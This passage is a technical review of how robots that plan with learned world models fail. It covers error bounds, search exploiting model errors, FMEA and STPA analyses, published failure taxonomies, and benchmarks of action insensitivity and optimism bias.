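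Overlap also limits the error in predicted total reward. If each step earns at most 1 point and the model has the correct reward function, a model with 98% overlap can misjudge a 30-step policy by at most 7.3 points out of 30. Older proofs subtract a full 2 percentage points of overlap at every step, rather than 2% of the overlap that remains. Over 100 steps, they allow an error of 99 points out of 100, which is almost no information, whereas Lobel and Parr's limit is 57. A planner that chooses the best policy in the model can score below the best real policy by up to twice the limit, because the model may overvalue the chosen policy and undervalue the best real one.

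The 45% figure depends heavily on errors being independent across steps. Suppose a test finds that 2% of predicted steps are wrong. If every step is wrong in a few runs with a shiny cup and no other run has errors, only 2% of 30-step runs contain an error. If no run has more than one error, 60% of runs contain one. The average rate is the same in both cases, so a catalogue entry needs the share of runs affected as well as the share of steps. The simulation lemma avoids the problem by requiring the 2% limit to hold in every state, which is much harder to verify than an average.

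Overlap is also an awkward measure for a robot arm. If the model predicts that the cup will be exactly 10.1 cm away and it ends up at 10.0 cm, the two outcomes don't overlap at all, and a one-millimetre error counts as a total one. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses distances instead. It assumes deterministic dynamics, the same starting state and the same fixed actions in both rollouts, and a one-step error of at most e everywhere the rollouts go. The error after k steps is then at most

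e × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

where L is the most by which the real dynamics can stretch the distance between two states in one step. As *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) explains for a similar bound, the outcome depends on whether L is below, equal to or above 1. With an error of 1 mm per step, the limit after 30 steps is about 1 cm for L = 0.9, 3 cm for L = 1, and 16 cm for L = 1.1. A peg sliding into a funnel is like the first case, since the funnel corrects small differences. A cup about to tip over is like the last.

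These are all upper limits, so they rule out worse errors but don't prove that errors will grow. In some systems, errors barely grow at first. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a world model for small drones, showed no meaningful compounding over the early steps. Around step 30, its measured error growth was about 0.06 per step, compared with 0.14 for a model that predicts the drone's state directly. Replanning also helps, because errors start accumulating afresh from each new observation. But *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists compounding error as an open problem and concludes that several methods reduce it but none eliminates it.

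### The safe horizon

Since some inversion is nearly always present, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks when large ones are impossible. It calls a model ε-exploitable if reality prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in one step, over all states and actions, so 98% overlap means δ = 0.02. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so a discount of 0.9 corresponds to about 10 steps. The theorem, which builds on Lobel and Parr's bound, rules out ε-exploitation on every policy set as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

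H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With a model error of δ = 0.02 and ε = 1 (one step's full reward), the safe horizon is about 8 steps. Halving the model error extends it to 11, and reaching 101 steps requires an error of 0.01%. If the effective horizon is instead fixed at 30 steps, with δ still 0.02, the theorem rules out only inversions larger than 11 points out of a possible 30.

The bound is tight, since a two-state example reaches it exactly, but most models are probably far from this worst case. In the two exploitable examples, the largest inversion was 0.66 with a bound of 8.79 in one, and 4.35 with a bound of 8.52 in the other. In another example, the model ranked every policy correctly even though the bound was 5.58.

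The formula would be hard to use on a real arm because testing gives an average error over the states tried, whereas δ is the maximum error over all states. If the model predicts exact positions and any miss counts as a total miss, δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε, or two steps in the example above. The paper also leaves continuous and partly observable states to future work. The general trade-off still applies, and a less accurate model calls for shorter plans.

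### How search finds rare errors

A planner doesn't meet prediction errors at the rate at which they occur. It collects many predictions and keeps the most attractive. Suppose that one candidate action sequence in 10,000 triggers a falsely attractive prediction, such as a cup that drifts into the gripper by itself. A planner that samples 1,000 independent candidates meets at least one of these with probability

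1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

in each planning step. If the robot plans 30 times during a task, the chance of meeting at least one is about 95%. An engineer who checked 1,000 random sequences before deployment would most likely have seen none.

A planner can encounter a false candidate without executing it, because the candidate's score must first beat those of the good ones. The cross-entropy method also averages the best sequences instead of taking the top one, so if the planner keeps 30, a single false one contributes a thirtieth of the average. The next batch may still contain more sequences like it, and after several rounds the search can settle on the error. Later candidates therefore depend on earlier ones, so the 9.5% strictly applies to a single batch. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026), planners that kept searching ended up failing between 0% and 68% of the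 problems they had already solved, depending on the model, task and planner.

The rate of 1 in 10,000 also depends on the sampling method. A planner that tries unusual movements may encounter false candidates far more often. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) warns that scoring more candidates makes over-optimism more likely, especially for actions that are rare in the training data. Predicting the same candidate several times doesn't help, because it averages out random variation but not systematic error.

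Search inflates scores even without rare, large errors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even when every estimate is right on average, because the chosen option is likely to be one that chance errors made look better. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to planners. For L nearly tied candidates with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, the expected overestimate grows slowly, roughly as σ√(2 log L). With 10 tied candidates, the chosen one looks about 1.5σ better than it is, and with 1,000, about 3.2σ better.

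If the candidates really are tied, this kind of disappointment doesn't mean the robot chose badly, only that it did worse than predicted. A gap between predicted and executed reward is therefore weak evidence of exploitation. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner received about 2 points less than predicted with ten-step plans. Some gap was expected because the paper's value estimates are biased upward by design. The paper found no evidence that its combined gradient-and-sampling planner exploited the model more than sampling alone did.

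Lu and colleagues give a condition under which the choice from a single batch of candidates is safe. They first set aside any error that shifting or rescaling all the predicted costs together would correct, since it can't change which candidate comes first. If the largest remaining error is r, the chosen candidate's true cost is at most 2r above the best one's, so the planner picks the best candidate when the true costs of the best two differ by more than 2r.

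The three grasps in the earlier example end 4, 7 and 11 cm from the target. If the model predicts 2, 5 and 9 cm, adding 2 to each prediction corrects them all, so r is 0. If it predicts 2, 5 and 1 cm, no shift or rescaling brings the largest error below 3.5 cm. The planner then picks the third grasp, which is 7 cm worse than the best, exactly the limit. But calculating r requires the true costs, so someone has to execute the candidates first. In Lu and colleagues' theorem, these costs are also distances between latent states, which may not match success at the task.

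### Entries for the catalogue

Theory supports five entries, though only two of them can start as inferred, and both of those have conditions attached.

| Failure class | What theory establishes | What a team must add | Status before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value inversion somewhere in a large policy set | An inverted pair exists | An argument that the finite-state theorem applies to the robot | Inferred for a finite system; hypothesised for a real arm |
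| Value inversion among the candidates a planner compares | A condition that rules it out for one batch | Executed outcomes for the candidates | Hypothesised |
| Compounding error | An upper limit on its growth | One-step errors where the robot operates, and error growth over longer rollouts | Hypothesised |
| Disappointment after selection | The chosen plan falls short of its prediction on average | Evidence that the model's errors are noisy and not pessimistic overall | Inferred once that evidence exists |
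| Rare false attraction | More samples make an encounter more likely | The rate under the planner's own sampling, and how often the planner chooses such a candidate | Hypothesised |

The first class has the strongest proof but is the least useful to an engineer. Nearly every imperfect model has an inverted pair somewhere, so finding one doesn't distinguish a good model from a bad one or suggest a repair. The second class does both, but it requires data from a specific planner.

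The simulation lemma and the safe horizon fit better in an entry's conditions field, since they are not failure classes. An entry for compounding error could state the longest rollout tested, the largest one-step error found, and the region of states the test covered. The region matters because the error limit does not apply outside it, and a planner that searches for good predicted outcomes may leave it.

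## Catalogues assembled from expert analysis and published work

The theorems cover wrong rankings and growing errors, but not a blocked camera, a gripper that opens late, or a score that ignores the glass beside the cup. A team can list failures like these before running any large test by questioning experts, working through the robot's design and reading published studies. Most of these entries are labelled "hypothesised" at first. The team can label a published failure count "measured", but only for the system in which the failures were counted.

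### Building the list in alternating passes

The most widely used procedure in information systems research comes from Nickerson and colleagues, who proposed it in 2013 to replace ad hoc lists. Its seven steps come down to this:

1. State who will use the taxonomy and for what. From that, derive one broad property to which every class must relate, called the meta-characteristic.
2. Set the conditions for stopping.
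3. Work in one of two directions. With many cases but little understanding of them, group the cases by shared features and name the groups. With good understanding but few cases, propose classes from concepts, then look for cases that fit.
4. Revise the taxonomy and check the conditions. If any of them fails, repeat step 3, in the other direction if that would help.

Suppose a team wants to know which part of the cup-grasping robot to repair. The meta-characteristic is then where the first error arises. The team starts from concepts and defines four classes, one each for the encoder, the world model, the score and the search. It then reviews 30 recorded failures and finds several in which the gripper opened too early and the log doesn't show which component was at fault. It adds an "unresolved" class, and perhaps a second dimension for the phase of the task, such as reaching, gripping or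 carrying. Because the taxonomy has changed, the team makes another pass.

Some stopping conditions are objective. Every case must have exactly one value in each dimension, the last pass must not have added, merged or split anything, and every class must contain at least one case. Others require judgement, such as whether the taxonomy is concise and whether it explains anything about the cases.

The rule that every class must contain at least one case suits a taxonomy of mobile apps better than a catalogue of failures. Applied strictly, it would remove every hypothesised failure, including the ones a team most wants to catch before they happen. A failure catalogue should instead keep its empty classes and mark them as empty. The rule that every case must fit into a class is too easy to satisfy, because adding a class called "other" is always enough.

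Researchers cite the method more often than they document using it. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021), in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, examined 160 articles that built a taxonomy. Of these, 77% used the method, but only 48% stated their stopping conditions and 22% reported the whole process clearly enough to meet all seven of the reviewers' criteria. Only about a third of the articles evaluated a taxonomy, most often by illustrating it with real examples. Kundisch and colleagues recommend at least one pass from cases and one from concepts. This seems particularly useful for robots, because published cases come mostly from tests that were convenient to run, and a pass from concepts can identify failures that those tests could not have shown.

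### Working outwards from a component

Failure mode and effects analysis gives experts a set of questions for the pass from concepts. An engineer takes one part of a system, lists the ways it could fail, and follows each to its consequences. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines the terms. A failure mode is the manner in which someone observes a failure, and its effects appear at three levels: on the part itself, on the next level up, and on the whole system. For the cup, one row of the analysis might look like this:

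| Item | Cup example |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | The world model predicts that a rim grip will hold, but it slips |
| Possible cause | Few failed rim grips in the training data |
| Local effect | The predicted rollout ends with the cup in the gripper |
| Next higher effect | The planner ranks the rim grip first |
| End effect | The arm drops the cup |
| Detection | The next camera image shows the cup on the table |
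| Compensating provision | The planner makes a new plan from that image |
| Severity | Set by the worst possible result, such as a scald if the cup holds hot coffee |

The three effects match the earlier distinction between a prediction error, a bad decision and a task failure, so recording them in a single row avoids treating them as three separate classes. The standard also uses the term "undetectable failure" for a failure mode that the operator has no way of noticing. Many errors in a latent state would fit that definition.

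The full procedure adds a ranking by severity and probability. A team with no test data can fill in the severity but would have to guess the probability. The standard also explicitly excludes software, and standards.ie lists it as withdrawn (*MIL-STD-1629 Revision A*, 1980). Its worksheet is still easy to reuse, but it works best on parts with a known set of ways to fail, such as a valve that can stick open or closed. Because a neural network can be wrong about any grasp, in any direction, the analyst has to decide which of those errors to list in the worksheet.

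### Working back from a loss

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) present system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for accidents in which no part fails as well as those caused by failures. They offer it as an alternative to analysing parts one at a time, which they argue works only when parts behave the same alone as they do together and interact in simple, known ways.

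One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which failed even though its sensors and software both worked as designed. The sensors in its legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, sets the same accident out as a control loop. A controller issues commands, receives feedback, and keeps a process model, meaning its current beliefs about the thing it controls. On the lander, false feedback made the process model wrong, and the wrong process model led to an unsafe command. In a robot that plans, the latent state and the world model together take the place of the process model. The four steps of STPA could then run as follows for the cup:

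1. **Losses and hazards.** The loss is a broken cup or a scald, and the hazard is a cup in the air without a secure grip.
2. **Control structure.** The planner sends movements to the arm, and two cameras send back images.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** The planner commands a lift while the grip is insecure.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The gripper hides the rim from both cameras, so secure and insecure grips produce almost the same latent state. The goal image shows only that the cup is off the table. The planner therefore has no reason to check the grip before lifting.

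Both components work correctly in the last step, since the encoder encodes what the cameras show and the planner minimises the distance it was given. An analysis of one component at a time could easily miss this scenario. The scenario also suggests a specific repair, such as having the robot lift the cup one centimetre and look again.

A diagram from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, associates failure mode and effects analysis with systems that are unreliable but not unsafe, and STPA with systems that are unsafe but not unreliable. A catalogue for planning needs to cover both kinds of failure, for example an arm that keeps dropping an empty plastic cup and one that delivers hot coffee every time but swings it past someone's face.

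Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, report that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Their handbook gives no numbers to support this and only refers readers to presentations at their own workshops. A longer list of scenarios is also not necessarily better, since some may never occur. The method also depends on the analyst. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal version of the last step, partly because new practitioners can get stuck there and partly to give reviewers a way to find gaps.

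### Three published schemes

A team can also start from an existing list. Three recent reviews each contain one, and they classify failures by different principles.

Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Safe World Models*, classify failures by where the first error arises. Their six stages follow the planning loop in order, covering the training data and camera images, the robot's internal picture of the present (its latent state), the predicted futures, the scoring and choice of a plan, its execution, and the logs and updates that shape later decisions. Each stage has three categories of failure that need no attacker, 18 in all. The boundaries are fairly precise. If a camera delivers an old image of a cup, the failure belongs to the first stage. If the image is current but the latent state still places the cup where it was a minute ago, the failure belongs to the second. An overconfident prediction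 is a third-stage failure, but if the planner ignores a correct warning of uncertainty, the failure belongs to the fourth.

The sixth stage covers failures that are easy to overlook. For example, a safety filter may replace the planner's chosen movement with a gentler one. If the log pairs the original movement with the outcome of the gentler one, the model will learn the wrong outcome for the original movement in the next round of training.

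Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, look for failures that recur in very different settings. Their survey covers over 400 works on physical, digital, social and scientific environments, and names five modes:

- **Compounding error:** small errors at each step grow over a rollout.
- **State aliasing and drift:** the model represents different situations as if they were the same.
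- **Controllability failure:** predictions respond too weakly to actions, so comparing actions is pointless. This is the action insensitivity that later experiments test for.
- **Exploitability and simulator escape:** the planner makes systematic use of loopholes in the simulator or the evaluation.
- **Calibration failure under distribution shift:** the model stays confident when conditions change and its predictions go wrong.

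This list is short enough to remember, but it is so broad that it loses some relevance to robots. Chu and colleagues say that loopholes are especially common in software environments. In a separate table, they name unstable contact as a common failure of physical simulators, but none of the five modes mentions contact. They also say that a useful simulator must obey the laws of its environment, but none of the modes covers a prediction that breaks those laws, such as a cup passing through the fingers.

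The third scheme sorts failures by what is visible in a model's output. Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, generated outputs from existing driving and robot models, inspected them for anomalies, and called the resulting classes pathologies. Theirs is the only one of the three reviews that includes its own tests.

### What the pathology study measured

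Baraldi and colleagues used separate criteria for generated video and for control. A video should have clear and correctly shaped objects (visual quality), keep them the same from frame to frame (temporal consistency), obey physics, and match the prompt or other input (condition consistency). Driving scenes must also obey traffic rules. For control, a robot or car should carry out the instruction and avoid collisions. Robots should also grasp properly, and cars should follow traffic rules.

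The videos came from three driving models (Panacea, Vista and MagicDriveDiT), two general video generators (Cosmos and Open-Sora Plan), and This&That, which generates robot scenes. The first five generated videos from the validation set of nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings, and This&That generated 100 scenes from a robot data set. Automated graders scored every criterion from 1 to 4, and the models' averages ranged from 2.3 for Vista to 2.7 for MagicDriveDiT. Temporal consistency received the lowest scores, from 1.8 to 2.2.

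These are average grades, so they don't show what share of the videos contained a fault. All six models scored between 3.0 and 3.2 for matching the prompt, which could mean that they are equally good at it or that the grader can't tell them apart. Baraldi and colleagues call human annotation more reliable. They also suggest that longer videos accumulate more errors, and point to Panacea, which scored 2.6 with only 8 frames. But MagicDriveDiT, listed with an output of 129 frames, scored higher. They attribute this to its extra input and different architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

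The robot test results are percentages. Octo and RT-1-X controlled a simulated WidowX arm, and RoboGen controlled a simulated Franka arm on a mobile base. The new tasks changed the instruction, for example by replacing "outside" with "inside", or involved delicate objects such as a laptop.

| System and test | Moved the correct object | Object reached target | Grasped the object |
|---|---|---|---|
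| Octo, 288 example subtasks | 47.9% | 16.0% | 46.5% |
| RT-1-X, 119 example subtasks | 16.5% | 1.7% | 9.1% |
| RoboGen, 4 example tasks | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Octo, 75 new subtasks | 16% | 0% | 9.3% |
| RT-1-X, 75 new subtasks | 29.3% | 4% | 14.7% |
| RoboGen, 7 new tasks | 100% | 71% | 14% |

Some of these figures are based on only a few cases. On new subtasks, RT-1-X's 4% represents three successes, while Octo had none. RT-1-X's percentages on the example subtasks correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 121, not the stated 119.

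RoboGen violated the physical criterion in 45.5% of its tasks, often several times per task, compared with isolated violations in 5% of tasks for the other two. That is five of 11 RoboGen tasks, with a 95% interval of about 21% to 72%. The arms, simulators and tasks also differed, and people judged RoboGen's runs, so the gap is weak evidence about which approach is safer. For the driving controllers, the study reports no rates, only examples such as a collision between two cars driven by separate copies of the same model.

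A larger problem for a catalogue of planning failures is that Octo and RT-1-X don't predict what will happen. They take an image and an instruction and output actions, so this report calls them policies. RoboGen uses a language model to set up tasks in a physics simulator, then trains or plans a solution there. Baraldi and colleagues count all three as world models because their definition includes models that output control signals. The percentages they report are measured, but they are rates of task failure in other kinds of system, so "closes the gripper before reaching the cup" remains a hypothesised class for a robot that plans with a learned model. The video scores are more relevant because the graders judged predicted scenes, but no planner used the videos to choose an action.

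### Where the schemes agree

Matching the classes by meaning instead of by name gives the following picture:

| Failure | Wang and colleagues | Chu and colleagues | Baraldi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors grow over a rollout | One class | One class | Suggested for long videos, not isolated |
| Different situations look the same to the model | Three classes: hidden state, detail lost in compression, stale memory | One class | None |
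| Prediction does not follow the action or instruction | One class, for actions | One class, for actions | One class, for prompts and instructions; scored |
| Planner exploits the model's errors | One class | One class, including loopholes in test software | None |
| Confidence is too high in new conditions | Two classes: changed conditions, wrong uncertainty | One class | None |
| Prediction breaks the laws of physics | No separate class | No separate class | One class; scored |
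| Robot executes a command late or wrongly | Three classes | None | Partly covered by grasping; counted |
| Bad records or updates damage the model | Three classes | None | None |

The reviews behind the first two schemes ran no experiments, so they support every class with citations. Many of the cited works report tests, but readers have to consult those works to find out what they tested.

The schemes come closest to full agreement in the row on following actions, but even there they mean different things by it. A video model can follow the instruction "pick up the cup" perfectly and still predict the same outcome for a firm grip and a loose one, and this error would not lower its score for matching prompts.

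The splits affect what an engineer does next. A diagnosis of "state aliasing" could lead to a new camera, a larger latent state or a memory that refreshes more often. Each of the three classes used by Wang and colleagues suggests one repair, but telling them apart in a real case requires records of the latent state. A video of the dropped cup alone supports at most the single broad class.

The gaps partly reflect how the reviewers searched. Baraldi and colleagues drew their classes from generated outputs, so they could not find a stale memory or a bad update. Wang and colleagues searched for work available up to September 2026 but did not count how many papers they found and rejected, and they say their 163 sources are not a complete census. They also say their evidence is limited in places. For example, few studies measure both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the risk of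 the plans chosen from its predictions.

### How a guess comes to look like a measurement

Two reviews that list the same failure may not be independent evidence of it, because both may rely on the same paper, and that paper may have offered only an argument. For instance, Wang and colleagues open with a hypothetical robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path and can't stop in time. If a second survey cited them for the claim that memory loss causes collisions, and a third cited both, the failure class would have two sources behind it even though nobody had recorded a collision.

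Citations in the existing schemes can make their support look broader than it is. Chu and colleagues cite the same three works for both state aliasing and calibration failure, and two of the three again for exploitability. The citations for state aliasing follow a sentence about remedies, not one about how often the failure occurs. Wang and colleagues cite MOPO and MOReL, two methods for learning from fixed data sets, under missing training coverage, wrong uncertainty and model exploitation. One work can legitimately support several classes, but adding up citations would count it several times.

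Later papers can also repeat a real measurement without its conditions. A review might cite Baraldi and colleagues for the claim that world models violate physics in 45.5% of robot tasks. The number would be accurate, but readers wouldn't know that it represents five of 11 tasks in one system that doesn't use a learned world model.

Wang and colleagues' coding rules partly guard against mistaking repeated citations for additional evidence. They give a result the same evidence label wherever they cite it, and they count a review used as a source only as background. Compilers of a catalogue can go further by tracing every citation to the first work that reports a test, then listing that test once, with its system and count. If the citations lead only to an argument, the failure class is hypothesised, however many papers repeat it.

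For state aliasing, Wang and colleagues cite PIGDreamer, a method tested on simulated control tasks in which the agent sees only part of the situation, and mark its use in deployment as untested. A team with a real arm would therefore list state aliasing as hypothesised and cite PIGDreamer as a reason to look for it. As a simple first check, the team could grip the cup once securely and once loosely, encode both camera views, and see whether the two latent states differ by more than those from two views of the same grip.

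## Experiments that change the actions or the training data

A controlled experiment can measure a failure class that was previously only hypothesised. The researcher changes one input, such as the action sequence or the mix of training data, keeps everything else the same, and records how the predictions change. Three studies from 2026 ran such experiments on a large scale. Together, they measured action insensitivity and optimism bias (predicting success for actions that fail), and tested whether gaps in the training data cause such failures.

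### Failures at three stages of the model

Hansen and Wang (*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, 2026) assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, ranging from robot manipulation and walking to arcade games. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks and held out the other 10. The model has an encoder, a dynamics model that predicts the next latent state, and a decoder.

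They use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what really happens, and they tie three classes of it to stages of the model:

- **Perceptual hallucination:** the encoder and decoder change the scene before the model has predicted anything. An unfamiliar maze, for example, may come back with the walls of a maze from the training data.
- **Action-marginalized hallucination:** the dynamics model's prediction hardly depends on the action. This is action insensitivity under another name.
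- **Scene-diverging hallucination:** a rollout of several steps comes to include an impossible event, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

The classes are useful to an engineer because they point to different components, but the test for the third class doesn't match its definition. The test counts a rollout as divergent if it is no closer to the real video than a still copy of the last frame. A blurred but physically sensible rollout can fail this test, and a rollout with a teleporting ball can pass it because the ball covers only a few pixels. The claim that impossible events occurred is inferred from the test score, not measured directly.

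Hansen and Wang also developed three warning signals that need no reference execution. The first decodes a predicted state, encodes it again and measures how much it has changed. The second measures how unsettled the prediction still is in the later steps of generation. The third repeats the prediction from different random noise and measures how much the results differ. All three rise with movement in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the amount of movement. On about 9,000 held-out clips, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality, so high readings usually accompanied poor rollouts.

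The next table shows how well each signal identifies the tasks with a given failure. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen affected task above a randomly chosen unaffected one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Signal | Stage it targets | Actions ignored | Rollout diverges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change after decoding and re-encoding | Encoder and decoder | 0.887 | 0.919 |
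| Unsettled prediction | Response to actions | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Disagreement between repeats | Multi-step rollout | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Movement in the scene | None | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest examples in the data | None | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | None | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The signal aimed at the encoder and decoder is best at finding ignored actions, while the one aimed at the response to actions is best at finding divergent rollouts. Movement alone finds divergent rollouts almost as well as any of the signals. Hansen and Wang reasonably take the agreement between their signals as evidence that the underlying problem is real. But this agreement also means that a high reading indicates a problem without showing which component to repair.

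### Tests for action insensitivity

Hansen and Wang test for ignored actions by shuffling. They measure the model's one-step prediction error on a batch of recorded clips, then give each clip the actions from another clip and measure the error again. The result is a ratio:

error with shuffled actions ÷ error with correct actions

A ratio of 1 means that the actions make no difference. Hansen and Wang count the actions as ignored when the ratio is below 1.1, meaning that wrong actions raise the error by less than 10%.

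The 1.1 threshold is a convention, and whether a model exceeds it depends on the clips. On the 10 tasks absent from its training data, the original model's average ratio was 1.08 on recordings of expert policies and 1.16 on recordings of people playing. The ratio may be lower on the expert recordings because expert policies take similar actions in similar situations, so shuffling often replaces an action with a similar one.

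The ratio can also rise without the model responding more strongly to actions, because its denominator, the error with correct actions, can fall. Suppose wrong actions always add 0.2 to the error. If better training lowers the error with correct actions from 1.0 to 0.4, the ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.5. Something similar may have happened when Hansen and Wang fine-tuned their model on episodes in which every action was zero. Such episodes contain no information about what different actions do, yet the average ratio on the unseen tasks rose from 1.29 to 1.55.

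Other tests change the actions more deliberately. *ActSWM* (2026), on world models for open-world games, compares the rollout for the recorded actions with the rollout for a sequence of zeros. It also requires that the action be recoverable from two consecutive latent states. Chu and colleagues recommend changing a single action in a sequence, then recording how often the outcome changes and by how much. They note that most benchmarks skip this kind of test and measure only output quality.

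Xu and colleagues made much cruder changes to 40 recorded episodes from ALOHA, a two-armed robot. They froze the actions, reversed their order, or opened both grippers. The model's predicted success values moved by less than 0.01. They did not execute the changed actions, so the experiment measured how little the predictions responded to the changes, but not how many predictions were wrong.

A weak response to a change in actions is sometimes correct. For example, opening a gripper 20 cm from a cup does not affect the cup. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) traced a weak response to its sources in a simple two-dimensional simulation. The environment damped much of the actions' effect, the observations hid many of the remaining differences, and the model weakened those that were still visible. The paper recommends checking that two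 action sequences lead to visibly different outcomes before attributing a weak response to the model.

The paper also points out that its checks don't establish whether the model responds in the right direction. A model that predicts the cup will move left when the arm pushes it right is sensitive to actions but useless for planning. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) proposes a measure of how faithfully a model reproduces the effects of different actions. The measure requires restarting the environment from exactly the same state for each action, so it is limited to simulation. It is still unknown whether models that score well on it also produce better plans.

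### Actions designed to fail

A test for optimism bias needs actions that ought to fail. *MiraBench* makes them by editing recorded successes, mostly from the GR-1 humanoid robot. It uses six edits: the grip is too weak, the hand releases early, the hand opens ahead of the arm's movement, the arms shake during contact, the wrists tilt, or the arm overshoots the object. The weak-grip edit halves the hand commands from 40% of the way through the episode onward, and the tilt edit turns the wrists by about 46 degrees.

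Six of the benchmark's 12 model configurations take raw motor commands. The other six take text, so they receive each edit as a description, such as a robot trying to pick up an apple with a grip force of 0.1 newtons.

Tests run at three levels. The first, physics, checks whether objects keep their shape and identity and fall or slide plausibly. The second, action following, checks whether the predicted video shows the task completed under normal actions with the objects intact. The third, failure preservation, measures the share of edited sequences for which the model avoids optimism bias. The order matters because a model that can't show a successful grasp is unlikely to show a false success.

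| Model | Object consistency | Normal task completed | Failure preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 21.3 | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| The same, further trained on GR-1 data | 43.3 | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 38.7 | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| The same, further trained on GR-1 data | 53.0 | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Wan 2.1 | 51.7 | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| Happy Horse | 92.0 | 96.0 | 56.4 |
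| Kling 3.0 Omni | 85.7 | 100.0 | 35.9 |

DreamDojo is a world model for robots, and the last three are general video generators that take text. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

A model that completes normal tasks doesn't necessarily preserve failures. Kling completed every normal task but preserved failure in only about a third of cases. Wan 2.1 has the best preservation score, but this may partly reflect weakness at the tasks themselves. In one published example, its video for the normal actions already shows the robot failing, so there was no success for it to repeat.

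*MiraBench* concludes that further training on mostly successful demonstrations improves ordinary task execution without teaching the model to represent failure. After this training, the smaller DreamDojo model's score for preserving failures fell by about half, while its task completion rose sharply. The larger model's preservation score was 12.8 both before and after. Nearly all the preservation scores match whole numbers out of 39, so the smaller model's fall would be from 19 cases to 9. This fall is suggestive, but it comes from a single pair of models. The larger DreamDojo models also preserved fewer failures than the smaller ones, so these results give no sign that size alone solves the problem.

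Human judgements support another of the benchmark's conclusions, that good-looking video is weak evidence of correct action following. Annotators watched 210 videos from the 14-billion-parameter DreamDojo model and rated motion quality as good or excellent in 60.4% of them. The robot completed its task in only 30.5% of the videos. In about two thirds of the failures, it jittered in place and did nothing effective.

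### How far to trust the automated graders

A vision-language model produced most of the scores in the table above, and *MiraBench* checked it against human annotations. The paper gives a headline total of 16,704 judgements on 906 videos, but its more detailed breakdown gives 11,495, which matches the number of listed videos multiplied by the questions asked about each. A catalogue should cite the smaller number or state both.

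The grader matched human judgments of task completion in 87.5% of 48 episodes and of whether objects stayed intact in 24 of 26. For optimism bias, it matched them in 87.8% of 294 cases, excluding borderline ones. But it flagged only a third of the Happy Horse rollouts that people considered biased, so that model's preservation score of 56.4 may be too high.

The grader's test for optimism bias is also closer to a test for action insensitivity. The grader looks at seven late frames from the normal rollout and the edited one, and for most models it checks whether the object is in the same place or state in both. If most frames look the same, it records optimism bias. If the predicted arm misses the cup in both rollouts, the cup stays in the same place and the grader records optimism bias, even though neither rollout shows a success.

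The annotators answered separate questions about optimism bias and predicted success. For the smaller DreamDojo model, they found optimism bias in 83.3% of videos but a predicted success under the edited actions in only 60.0%. A catalogue should therefore list "the outcome does not change" and "the model predicts success" as separate classes.

The paper reports conflicting values for these human-judged rates, so anyone citing them should first recount them from the raw annotations. Happy Horse's bias rate is 62.1% in the text and an appendix but 35.7% in the pilot study's table. The smaller DreamDojo model's rate is 83.3% in the appendix and 23.3% in the pilot table, and Wan 2.1's is 3.4% and 50.0%, respectively. Counting borderline cases in only one place can't explain the differences, because it would shift all three rates in the same direction.

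### Presumed and verified failures

*MiraBench* assumes that each of its edits would prevent success under correct physics, so it treats the edited actions as failures by design. Xu and colleagues used the same six families of edits but executed every edited sequence before labelling it. On LIBERO-Goal, a group of simulated manipulation tasks, they applied each edit at five strengths. Of the resulting 1,680 runs, 484 failed and 1,196 succeeded.

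| Edit | Failed, all strengths | Failed, greatest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Arm overshoots the object | 33 of 280 (12%) | 8 of 56 |
| Hand opens ahead of the arm | 12 of 280 (4%) | 5 of 56 |
| Arm shakes during contact | 74 of 280 (26%) | 30 of 56 |
| Grip too weak | 122 of 280 (44%) | 40 of 56 |
| Early release | 140 of 280 (50%) | 40 of 56 |
| Wrist tilted | 103 of 280 (37%) | 35 of 56 |
| All edits | 484 of 1,680 (29%) | 158 of 336 (47%) |

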